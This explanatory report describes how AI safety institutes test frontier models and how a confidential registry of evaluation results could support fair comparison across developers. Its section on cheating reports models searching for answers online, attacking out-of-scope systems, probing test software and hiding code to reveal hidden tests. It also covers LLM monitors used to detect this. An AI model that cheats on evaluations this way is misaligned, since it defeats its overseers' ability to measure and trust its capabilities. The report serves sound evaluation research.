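# AI safety institutes as holders of evaluation results: confidential registries and comparison across developers

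## What AI safety institutes do and what a capability evaluation produces

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. The two main ones, in Britain and the United States, test models from competing companies, often before their public release. As a by-product of this testing, each institute has accumulated results that no single company could assemble for itself. A registry of such results, meaning a structured store with controlled access that holds records from several developers, is still largely a proposal.

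### Where the institutes came from

The British government announced a taskforce on foundation models in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, the month of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. The institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025. It describes itself as a directorate of the UK's science department.

The Biden administration set up the American AI Safety Institute in the same month, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new emphasis on competitiveness and foreign threats, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing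 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. NIST used that name in November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a call for comment on a draft about measuring how much AI helps its users. This report calls the centre CAISI because most of what the public knows about its testing dates from when it had that name.

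*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the two institutes with Japan's as a "first wave" of technical government bodies that have a mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no regulatory powers. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the British institute would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions. It argues for government testing because outsiders could not verify the tests developers ran on their own models, and because some national security questions require secret knowledge that only a state has.

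The institute can warn of risks. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that in November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that UK AISI believes, but is not certain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them.

The European Union's AI Office, which opened in early 2024, does much of what an institute does, including evaluating general-purpose models, but it also regulates the market under the EU AI Act and can enforce its rules. UK AISI and CAISI depend on voluntary agreements with developers. Araujo and colleagues think their government status helps them negotiate these agreements, partly because a company that refuses may bring stricter rules on itself.

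### One evaluation from start to finish

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Suppose a developer is a few weeks from releasing a new model, and an institute wants to know how much the model could help someone break into computer systems. The procedure in this example largely follows *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, in which Britain's AI Security Institute describes how it worked in its first year.

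Much of the work happens before anyone at the institute tests the model. Staff first set out a pathway to harm, identifying who the attacker is, what the attack requires, and where a model might make it easier. They then choose tasks that stand in for those steps. Many of the tasks have to be proxies, since directly testing a model's ability to cause large-scale harm would be dangerous, and experts must check that success on a proxy is evidence of the real capability. Staff also need more than one task. UK AISI found that performance can differ greatly between areas of cyber security, so a model that fails in one may still be useful to an attacker in another.

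The team also sets its baselines, scoring rules and analysis plan in advance, and reviews a draft of the report before there are any results. This leaves the team less to improvise when a release date is close. UK AISI compares the practice to preregistration in experimental science.

Pre-deployment access is an evaluator's use of a model before its public release, and its quality varies. The public version has training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests, so UK AISI also asks for a "helpful only" version and the ability to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) that American developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. UK AISI also wants conversations with the developer's own testers,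 and guarantees that the developer will not log the test sessions, because a company with a copy of the questions could train on them, even by accident.

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack a computer, it needs a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions during a test and records what it does. In a cyber test, the harness might give the model a command line on an isolated machine, run each command the model writes, return the output, and repeat this until the model finishes or uses up its budget. UK AISI often uses "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has to find a string of characters somewhere in the target system. It writes its tests in Inspect, its own open-source framework, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators have adopted, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh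 and Camilleri, 2026).

Elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, takes up much of the remaining time. Testers rewrite prompts, adjust settings, add tools, fine-tune the model or break its safeguards. A weak first result may only reflect a bad prompt or the wrong tool, so a capability score is usually better read as a lower bound on what the model can do, reached with a given amount of effort. The AI Security Institute conceded that it was still a long way from being able to claim that it could match what a determined attacker might get out of the same system. Elicitation can also push a score too high if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use for the test. They can avoid this by tuning on one set of tasks and measuring on another.

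A model can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next because its output is partly random, so testers run each task several times. If the model succeeds in 6 of 10 runs, its estimated success rate is 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 15 percentage points. With 60 successes in 100 runs, the standard error falls to about 5 points.

These tests also contain few tasks, and repeated runs cannot remove the uncertainty this causes. For *T* tasks with *n* runs each, the variance of the average score is roughly *B/T + W/(nT)*, where *B* is the variance in the true success rate between tasks and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same task. In a hypothetical test of 20 tasks with an average success rate of 50% and a standard deviation of 35 points between tasks, one run per task gives a standard error of about 11 points. Ten runs per task reduce it to 8.2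 and a hundred to only 7.9, whereas 80 tasks with ten runs each would reduce it to 4.1. The calculation assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of what matters, which is hard to establish for cyber attacks and harder for biology.

Scoring is simple when there is a flag to find. For open-ended questions, experts write a rubric of what a good answer contains, and human graders or another language model apply it. UK AISI calibrates its automatic graders against scores from human experts. The institute can also give partial credit for intermediate steps, so a test that today's models fail still shows how close they are getting. Evaluators then need a baseline for the score, which may be the performance of people on the same tasks or of earlier models.

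How thorough an evaluation can be depends on the time available. UK AISI described three tiers of testing, more as an aim than as settled practice. The first uses automated tests and takes one to two weeks, including checks and a report. The institute had low confidence that these tests find the most a model can do. A worrying result leads to a second tier, which takes another one to two weeks and adds bespoke elicitation and some work by human experts. The third can last several weeks and includes full expert "red teaming", in which specialists probe the model by hand, and sometimes experiments that compare people working with and without the model. Red teaming gives a richer picture than automated tests but is less repeatable, since the experts usually try each scenario only once.

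Finally, the institute reports to the developer, ideally early enough for the company to make changes before release. It has to explain enough for the developer to trust the finding and act on it, without revealing the whole test. When the AI Security Institute wrote its account, it was still working out how to disclose findings that involve national security.

A capability evaluation produces a score for one version of a model, using one set of tasks, one harness and a certain amount of effort. The score's margin of error covers only part of the uncertainty. Running more tests reduces the statistical error but does not show whether better elicitation would have doubled the score.

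### Capabilities and safeguards, before release and after

Institutes also run safeguard tests, which measure how well a model's protections withstand people trying to get around them. A refusal in a safeguard test shows the protection working, but in a capability test it hides what the model could have done. Someone who has access only to the public version of a model and gets no useful answer about a toxin cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer.

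DualChem, a recent benchmark, measures both capabilities and safeguards. Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, worked with CAISI on the benchmark, which has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models and told FedScoop that they were generally around 50% accurate, with the best near 67%. These figures measure capability rather than safeguards, but Scale also found that models which recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. Scale keeps the questions private because models can learn a widely distributed test and score well on it without being any better at chemistry.

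Testing continues after release. Developers add web search, longer memory or new tools to models already in use, and outsiders find better ways to run them, so an earlier result may understate what a model can now do. Later tests catch some of these changes and provide baselines for the next model. They are also the only tests an institute can run without the developer's help. This is easiest with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. With a closed model, the institute can test only the public version, with its safeguards in place, unless the developer agrees to give it more access.

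### What a developer can see and what an institute can see

A developer knows its own unreleased model far better than any institute does, because it has the training history, the internal test results and months of use. It knows almost nothing about a rival's unreleased model. Once the rival releases that model, the developer can buy access and run its own tests, but by then the rival is working on the successor.

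An institute with access to both companies knows less about each company's models than the company itself does, but it can compare them. If two developers each had an unreleased model that could complete a network attack that every model on the market had failed, each might think the result was peculiar to its own training or that it was ahead of its competitors. An institute that had tested both models would know that both developers had reached the capability at about the same time, and that withholding one model would not be enough to keep the capability from being released.

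The companies cannot easily close this gap by sharing information directly. The UK government pointed out in 2023 that competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what companies can share, and suggested that its institute could act as a "trusted intermediary" between them.

AI safety institutes now have a substantial body of evaluation results to draw on as intermediaries. UK AISI reported in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 models. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of leading models that were unreleased at the time. These totals measure different things, since an institute can evaluate one model several times, and neither shows how many models from different companies went through the same test. The US figure may be slow to be updated. ABC News' *Staff at the US center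 for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

The collection also has gaps, because an institute without legal powers sees only what developers choose to show it. In a letter published in September 2026, UK AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Press reports that month said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. By then Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month, Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.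 In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, The Indian Express reported. The announcement named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not give the full list.

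## What a registry of evaluation results would contain

A registry of evaluation results is a structured store of records. Each record contains one result with the information needed to interpret it, including at least the model version, the test version, the settings, the score and its uncertainty. A spreadsheet of bare scores lacks this information, and a folder of written reports lacks the structure needed to search for every test that used a particular harness, so neither is a registry.

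### Models, incidents, leaderboards and system cards

A registry of models lists which models exist and who is responsible for them. Each model has one entry there, but it could have dozens in a registry of evaluation results, one for each test and set of conditions. When a developer declines to submit a model for testing, as Kelly reported of Anthropic, the results registry has no entry for that model, and an analyst needs the registry of models to notice the gap.

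An evaluation record describes a planned test and exists even if nothing went wrong, whereas an incident database covers things that went wrong, usually after release. Other regulators keep the two separate. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration lists medical devices in one system and collects reports of harm from them in another.

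Public leaderboards rank models by score, often with little information about how testers obtained the scores. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) notes that leaderboards frequently leave out basic settings, such as how many answers the testers sampled from the model. Public leaderboards also can't include results that are too sensitive to publish.

A system card is a document in which a developer describes its own model, usually at release. It can be detailed, but it covers only that developer's model and the tests the developer chose to report. An institute could copy a score from a system card into its registry, as long as the record showed where the score came from.

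### The 2024 proposal for national registries

McKernon and colleagues set out a detailed plan for a government registry of models rather than evaluation results. They propose that each national government keep a central, confidential database of frontier models (the most capable ones), and that developers register a model before releasing it to the public. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of their 2024 report, had already called for a national registry of large AI models with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, who also collaborated on the report.

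Developers would report the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, an outline of its architecture, its intended use, and how they secure it and monitor it after release. They would also report the results of any evaluations they had run. The proposal leaves out data centre locations, partly because a leak could expose the sites to sabotage.

One proposal considers using capability tests to decide which models belong in the registry, but judges the tests of the time inadequate and suggests proxies. A model would qualify if its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or 10¹⁴ tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or if it uses at least 10¹² parameters at a time when running. For models with a demonstrated high-risk capability, or with training data mainly from a high-risk field such as biological weapons, 10²³ operations would be enough.

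Much of the proposed registry's design comes from other industries. The FDA lets a drug company register medicines together if they have the same active ingredient and differ only in dose, and the registry would similarly let developers group similar models into a family. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's most capable members by some margin, for example 20% in size or training compute. The EU's chemicals register, REACH, publishes how each substance is classified but keeps its full composition confidential. The AI registry would publish even less, letting the public check only whether a given model was registered. Just as banks must verify their customers' identities, businesses would have to verify that the models they used were registered. Developers who failed to register their models would face fines.

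The authors are more cautious about evaluations. They would not require any particular test, because they thought the science was too immature and that a weak test could convince the public that a dangerous model was safe. Developers would instead share whatever tests they had already run. The suggested list covers:

- the types of evaluation
- the methods
- the main scores
- results on individual test items, where possible
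- the outcome of red teaming
- the risks found and proposed mitigations
- any mismatch between the model's behaviour and its intended goals

The authors would make evaluations compulsory once better ones existed.

This would give a government results from every major developer, but they would be hard to compare because each company would send results from different tests run in different ways. Grouping models into families is also a problem, because a version no larger than its predecessor may need only a name in the registry, even if extra training has made it much better at one dangerous task. The authors would also require a full entry after a 20% jump on a test of a dangerous capability, but they concede that reliable tests of this sort did not yet exist. A registry of results therefore has to identify the exact version behind each score.

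### One record, field by field

Batzner and colleagues show that scores are hard to interpret without their context. Meta's LLaMA 65B was reported to score both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, because the testers had used different harnesses. The researchers designed a common format for public results and a community database to hold them. By May 2026 the database contained more than 200,000 results, which had arrived in 31 different formats.

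The record below adapts their format to an imaginary test by a government institute. It adds some fields that are less useful in a database of public results, such as the state of the model's safeguards and who may read the record.

| Field | Sample entry | Why an analyst would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Record number and status | 0412, current | To cite the result and check whether a correction has replaced it |
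| Origin | Institute's own test, taken from the original logs | To judge how far to trust the score and avoid counting one test twice |
| Model version | Developer B, checkpoint of 3 March, unreleased | To tell whether the result applies to the model now on sale |
| Access | Through the developer's servers | To look for differences caused by how the developer ran the model |
| Safeguards | Removed by the developer | To separate what the model can do from what the public can get it to do |
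| Test version | Network intrusion set 2.1, 20 tasks | To find other models that took the same test |
| Harness | Version 5.3, no internet access | To trace affected results if someone finds a fault |
| Elicitation and limits | Three days of prompt tuning on separate tasks, 2 million tokens per attempt | To tell a weak model from a weak effort |
| Score | 50% of attempts succeeded; higher means more capable | To compare it with people and other models |
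| Uncertainty | Standard error of 8.2 points, ten runs per task | To tell a real difference from chance |
| Dates | Tested 10–14 March, recorded 20 March | To place the result in a trend |
| Evidence | Location of transcripts and task-level scores | To check or redo the scoring |
| Permitted readers | Cyber team and Developer B | To decide whether a colleague or a partner institute may see it |

A registry should state whether higher or lower scores are better because, as Batzner and colleagues point out, a score of 0.31 could be good on a test of toxic language and poor on a test of coding. They also leave unknown settings blank and mark them as missing, so that nobody mistakes a software default for what the testers used. An institute should do the same, since no later statistical adjustment can recover a setting that nobody wrote down.

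An institute would have to make some of the public format's optional fields compulsory. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which reproduces the format's list of fields, marks the test date as optional. This is sensible for a database that takes old scores from papers and websites, which may not give a date. But an institute that wants to know when models acquired a capability needs the date of each test, and it can require its staff to enter it.

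Software can fill in much of the record automatically. According to AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, a reference page for the Inspect framework, each log has fields for the task version, the model, the time and token limits, the isolated test environment and the exact revision of the code. The log can also show whether the code had unsaved changes, and whether a request meant for one model fell back to another. Without the fallback entry, an analyst might credit one model with another's answers. The page describes what Inspect can log, not which logs UK AISI keeps or for how long. A person will still need to record some information, such as how many days the team spent improving its prompts before the recorded runs.

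Task-level results are worth keeping as well as the average. If one model attempted 20 tasks and another attempted 15 of them, an analyst with both sets of results can compare the models on the 15 they share. The transcripts may contain secret test questions and dangerous answers, so it makes sense to store them separately and let fewer people read them. Batzner and colleagues already put such data in a companion file that links back to the main record.

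### How a record arrives

The institute's own tests should produce the fullest records, because its staff have the logs and know what went wrong during the test. But NIST says evaluators from across the US government may take part in CAISI's evaluations, so even for these tests the record should name the agency that ran them.

A developer can also report its own results. It may have run far more tests than an institute has time for, including tests on earlier versions of the model. But it has a commercial interest in the outcome and can choose which results to send unless a law specifies what it must report. The institute may also be unable to check how hard the developer tried to elicit a dangerous capability.

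The remaining route is through an institute in another country. Early in its work, UK AISI signed a memorandum of understanding with its American counterpart and began joint testing. In May 2026 UK AISI announced an agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute to collaborate on evaluation methods and share research findings, which need not include individual evaluation records. A partner's record may be as carefully prepared as the institute's own, but the partner may have removed details it cannot share or set conditions on who else may see the result.

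Batzner and colleagues use one field to record whether the model's developer or an independent party ran the test, and another to record whether the result came directly from a run or from a document such as a paper or leaderboard. An institute would need both. If two institutes test a model together and the developer then quotes their score in its system card, one institute's registry could receive the same result from its own staff, the partner institute and the developer. An analyst who could not see where each entry came from might mistake this one test for three that agreed.

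Recording who produced each result also lets users check one group of results against another, which they could not do if the registry merged all scores into one column. If developers' scores on a dangerous task were consistently lower than the institute's scores for the same models, the developers might be eliciting less of the models' capability.

### Hard cases

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and never release most of them. McKernon and colleagues would not require developers to register these, because their rules apply only at public release. A registry of results should include a checkpoint if someone has tested it. Leaving out results such as CAISI's for unreleased models would make a capability appear to have emerged later than it did. The record needs an identifier from the developer, since the model may have no public name. If the developer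 later releases a related model, the institute can link the two records, but it should not give the released model the checkpoint's score.

The definition also covers a model with its safeguards removed, but that model needs its own record. If a model succeeds in 50% of attempts at a cyber test without safeguards and 5% with them, the average of the two figures is useless. How the developer removed the safeguards also matters, because switching off an external filter leaves the model unchanged, whereas training it to stop refusing alters its parameters and may slightly alter its abilities. The retrained model should therefore count as a separate version, linked to the public one.

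When a developer updates a model after a test, the result applies only to the old version. The registry should list the new version as untested instead of carrying the old score forward. A model's name does not always identify the version. McKernon and colleagues note that "GPT-3" referred to eight models when OpenAI published it and has referred to at least 50 since. Some developers put a date in each version's name but others do not, so two testers who use the same name months apart can reach different systems. An update that only adds a tool such as web search also needs a new record.

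The most awkward case is a fault that nobody notices for months. According to a commentary in SC Media, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs in the summer of 2026 and found three cases in which models had reached real systems from third-party test environments. OpenAI disclosed that a supposedly isolated environment used in a test with the evaluation company Irregular could reach the public internet. Irregular later said that its customers' disclosures all resulted from the same problem in one test scenario.

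The commentary argues that every run should leave a dated record of the harness version, the network access it really had, the targets and the safeguard settings. If a fault is found, the evaluator can then search for the affected runs instead of reconstructing them by hand, perhaps after the logs have expired. The commentary is written for companies that buy tests, but the argument applies even more strongly to a government institute. Using one harness for every developer makes results easier to compare, but it also means that one fault can affect results from all of them.

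Suppose the institute discovers that harness 5.3, from the sample record, could not connect to the target machine in 4 of the 20 tasks. Developer B's model scored zero on those four, whatever its ability. It averaged 62.5% on the other 16, against 50% in the record. If the institute had tested Developer A's model with version 5.2, which worked, Developer B's model would have looked weaker than it was. Staff would need to find every result from version 5.3, remove the four tasks or run them again, and compare the developers' models only on tasks that worked for both.

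A registry should correct results without erasing the originals. Inspect lets a user mark part of a test as invalid and attach the time, author and reason. It can also correct a score while keeping the earlier value in the log, according to AISI's *Log Files*. Batzner and colleagues never change a record once they have accepted it. They give a corrected result a new record and add a pointer to it from the old one. A result based on faulty data stays in place with a retraction notice. They describe this procedure as a proposal because they had not yet had a dispute to test it on.

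Creating a new record for each correction seems better, because other people will have used the old result. For example, a minister may have received a briefing based on the 50% figure. If the briefing lists the records it used, staff can find the briefing, recalculate the figure and tell the minister what changed.

### What the institutes hold now

No AI safety institute appears to have announced a formal registry of evaluation results as of October 2026. The British and American institutes have kept at least some of their results, but little is public about how they keep them.

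UK AISI's holdings are better documented. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies before it published a selection of aggregated figures in 2025. These include charts of how models performed over two years on its private biology and chemistry questions and its cyber tasks. To draw them, the institute must have kept scores from different models, each with some kind of date. The charts do not show whether it can also search those scores by harness version or trace a correction. UK AISI has said it cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material, so it could have a more complete store that the public does not know about.

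Less is known about CAISI's records. NIST has said that its agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, but it has not said how the centre stores what it learns. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. That work could help with collecting sensitive results, though it is not a plan for a registry. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but had not published the text when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, so outsiders could not check whether it included any terms on storing results.

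## When results from different developers can be compared

If Developer A's model scores 60% on a test and Developer B's scores 50% on a test of the same name, A's model may not be more capable. The testers may have given it more time, allowed it more attempts or switched off safeguards that were active for B's model. An analyst can attribute the gap to the models only after ruling out explanations like these.

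### How test conditions change a score

Capability results from different developers can be compared only if the models' safeguards were in the same state during testing, because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares a Chinese open-weight model with American ones, CAISI tested the capabilities of versions of the American models without their external safeguards. These versions could still refuse because of their training, but did so less often than the public versions would have. Their scores are therefore not comparable with a score for another company's public model.

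Small differences in the prompt also affect scores. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. The other four models in the assessment's results table all scored within three points of GLM-5.2 on each of the three tests, so the prompt made more difference than the choice of developer.

The number of attempts can have a larger effect. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each try and the tries are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. One tester could report 30% and another 83% for the same model, and both would be right. Telling the model that an answer was wrong before it tries again can also affect the result, since the model can then rule out that answer.

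Finally, two tests with the same name may contain different tasks or use different scoring. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used at most 100 tasks from each of several public benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, and they warn that their scores are not directly comparable with published ones. CAISI scores ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, by averaging across tasks, which differs from the official scoring method.

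### Computing budget

Testers often set a low limit on the tokens a model can use for a task because tokens cost money. UK AISI studied the effect of these limits in 2026. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, wrote the technical paper. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) gives a shorter account with further results.

The researchers ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five tests of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Every model used the same harness and had between 5 and 30 million tokens per run, depending on the test. When a run outgrew the model's context window, the model summarised its earlier work and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five times without. The researchers also used earlier results from UK AISI's cyber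 tests, which brought the total to 12 models.

Raising the budget from the level typical of published tests to the study's limit had very different effects:

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
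| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without, so part of the benefit of a large budget depended on feedback about which answers were wrong.

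UK AISI also reports that performance on the two software tests rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The gains in the table are small because they are measured from a different starting point. Published software engineering tests often allow far more than a million tokens, so they already capture most of the improvement.

The effect was strong in cyber security. UK AISI tested ten models on 71 "capture the flag" tasks, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. About 8% of the tasks were not solved by any model using fewer than 10 million tokens. UK AISI also estimated each model's 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, this rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. If an institute gave one developer's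 model the smaller budget and another's the larger, it could report a sevenfold difference in time horizon between two equally capable models.

A low token limit distorts the result because longer tasks need more tokens. UK AISI found that the fewest tokens any successful run used on a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. An hour's work for a person took a model millions of tokens. In one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model reached the end with fewer than 30 million. A model that fails such a task under a low limit may have failed only because it ran out of tokens.

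Giving every model the same token budget makes a comparison fairer, but testing at only one budget is not enough. Newer models generally gain more from extra tokens, so two models could tie at 2 million tokens and be far apart at 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range. If a registry stored the number of tokens each successful run used, an analyst could calculate the score at any lower budget without running the test again.

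Institutes also need to count tokens the same way. McFadyen and colleagues count all the tokens a model reads or writes. CAISI uses a weighted total, in which an output token counts in full, a unique input token counts as 0.23 and every input token, including repeats, adds 0.02. Suppose a model writes 100,000 tokens and reads 500,000 unique ones, but rereads them so often that its total input is 10 million. The run comes to 10.1 million tokens by the first method and 415,000 by the second, so a budget of "1 million tokens" would stop it early only under the first.

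### Cheating

A model can pass a task without having the skill the task is meant to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as using an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach a goal by a shortcut. The definition does not require an intention to deceive.

UK AISI looked for cheating in its cyber tests, which allow models to attack some systems but not others. It used another language model to review each run and flag attempts to cheat. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how many cases it missed by testing it on cheating they had found by hand.

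All five models in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target and probed the test software for answers. UK AISI treats the rates as minimum estimates because the monitor may have missed some attempts. It found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated.

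These differences could bias a comparison between developers. In the extreme case where every cheating attempt turned a fail into a pass, GPT-5.4 would gain about 14 points and Mythos Preview about 8. This would create a six-point gap unrelated to hacking skill. UK AISI's staff read transcripts by hand to prevent this, and the institute believes that no model cheated successfully in its published results, though it cannot rule out unnoticed cases.

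Cheating may also be easier to catch in one developer's models than in another's. UK AISI did not have full access to the written reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases. Questioning the models afterwards was not a good substitute, since they described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

How testers score cheating can matter more than how often it happens. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. With METR's standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass, and in another it extracted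 source code that contained the expected answer.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

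The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, under METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. An analyst who took the other developers' figures from METR but counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success would reach a different conclusion about which developer was ahead.

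Each of the three rules can bias the result. Counting cheating as failure gives the model no credit for a shortcut, but the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative. METR considered none of the figures robust, but judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

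When a model cheats by exploiting a loophole in a task, the best solution, if there is time, is to close the loophole and run the task again. Otherwise, a registry should keep the original outcome of every run and note any cheating, so that an analyst can treat cheating the same way for every developer. The scores may still not be fully comparable, because METR thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat.

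### Putting different tests on one scale

Institutes replace tasks as models improve, so two developers' models may have been tested on different versions of a test under otherwise identical conditions. Exam boards have a similar problem when students take different versions of an exam. Statisticians developed item response theory to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, and it can be applied to models and tasks in the same way.

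A common version of the theory gives the probability that a model solves a task as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If *a* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and if *a* is 2, it succeeds 88% of the time. A task with a low *a* says little about ability, perhaps because success depends mainly on luck.

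Suppose Developer A's model took version 1 of a cyber test and scored 69%, while Developer B's took version 2 and scored 50%. Each version has 20 tasks, ten of which are in both. For simplicity, assume that *a* is 1 for every task and that the tasks within each group of ten are equally hard. The percentages in italics are predictions for tasks the model did not take.

| | Ten older tasks | Ten shared tasks | Ten newer tasks |
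|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A's model | 88% | 50% | *12%* |
| Developer B's model | *95%* | 73% | 27% |

The scale has no natural zero, so the analyst can set the difficulty of the shared tasks to 0. Developer A's model solved half of them, which gives it an ability of 0, and Developer B's model solved 73%, which gives it an ability of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. A's model solved 88% of the older tasks, so their difficulty must be about −2. B's model solved 27% of the newer ones, so their difficulty must be about 2.

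The formula now predicts that developer A's model would have solved about 12% of the newer tasks and scored 31% on version 2, compared with 50% for B's. B's model was more capable, and its original score was lower because it had taken a harder test. In practice, a program estimates all the abilities and difficulties at once by finding the values that best fit the results.

This comparison would be impossible without the shared tasks. The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to the ability of B's model and to the difficulty of every task it took would leave the predicted scores unchanged. An institute could not tell from the results whether B's model was better and its tasks harder, or the reverse. It could also link the versions by running a third model on both, which is a good reason to keep testing a few old models whenever the tasks change.

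The link is reliable only if the shared tasks stay out of training data and run under the same conditions each time. If Developer B had trained its model on them, the 73% would partly reflect memorization. The calculation would then overestimate the model's ability and therefore the difficulty of the newer tasks, so every later model tested on those newer tasks would look better than it was. For this reason, shared tasks need more protection than tasks an institute plans to use once. If the conditions varied, a change of harness would look like a change in ability.

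Ten shared tasks would in any case be too few for a precise comparison. If the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average gap of 23 points would have a standard error of about 9.5, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 42 points.

A single ability score is also a simplification. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, but that its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. CAISI fitted one statistical model to all the results and another to the cyber results alone. An institute that wants to know about a particular danger should also fit a separate model to the results for that danger, because strength in mathematics can offset weakness in hacking in a combined score, or the reverse.

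### Telling a real difference from chance

Even on one scale, two models can appear to differ because of the tasks an institute happened to choose. In the first section's example of 20 tasks with ten runs each, the standard error was 8.2 points. An analyst who treated the 200 runs as independent observations would calculate a standard error of only 3.5 points, and would often report a difference that did not exist. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* confirms in its tests that methods which ignore the grouping of results can produce false differences between models.

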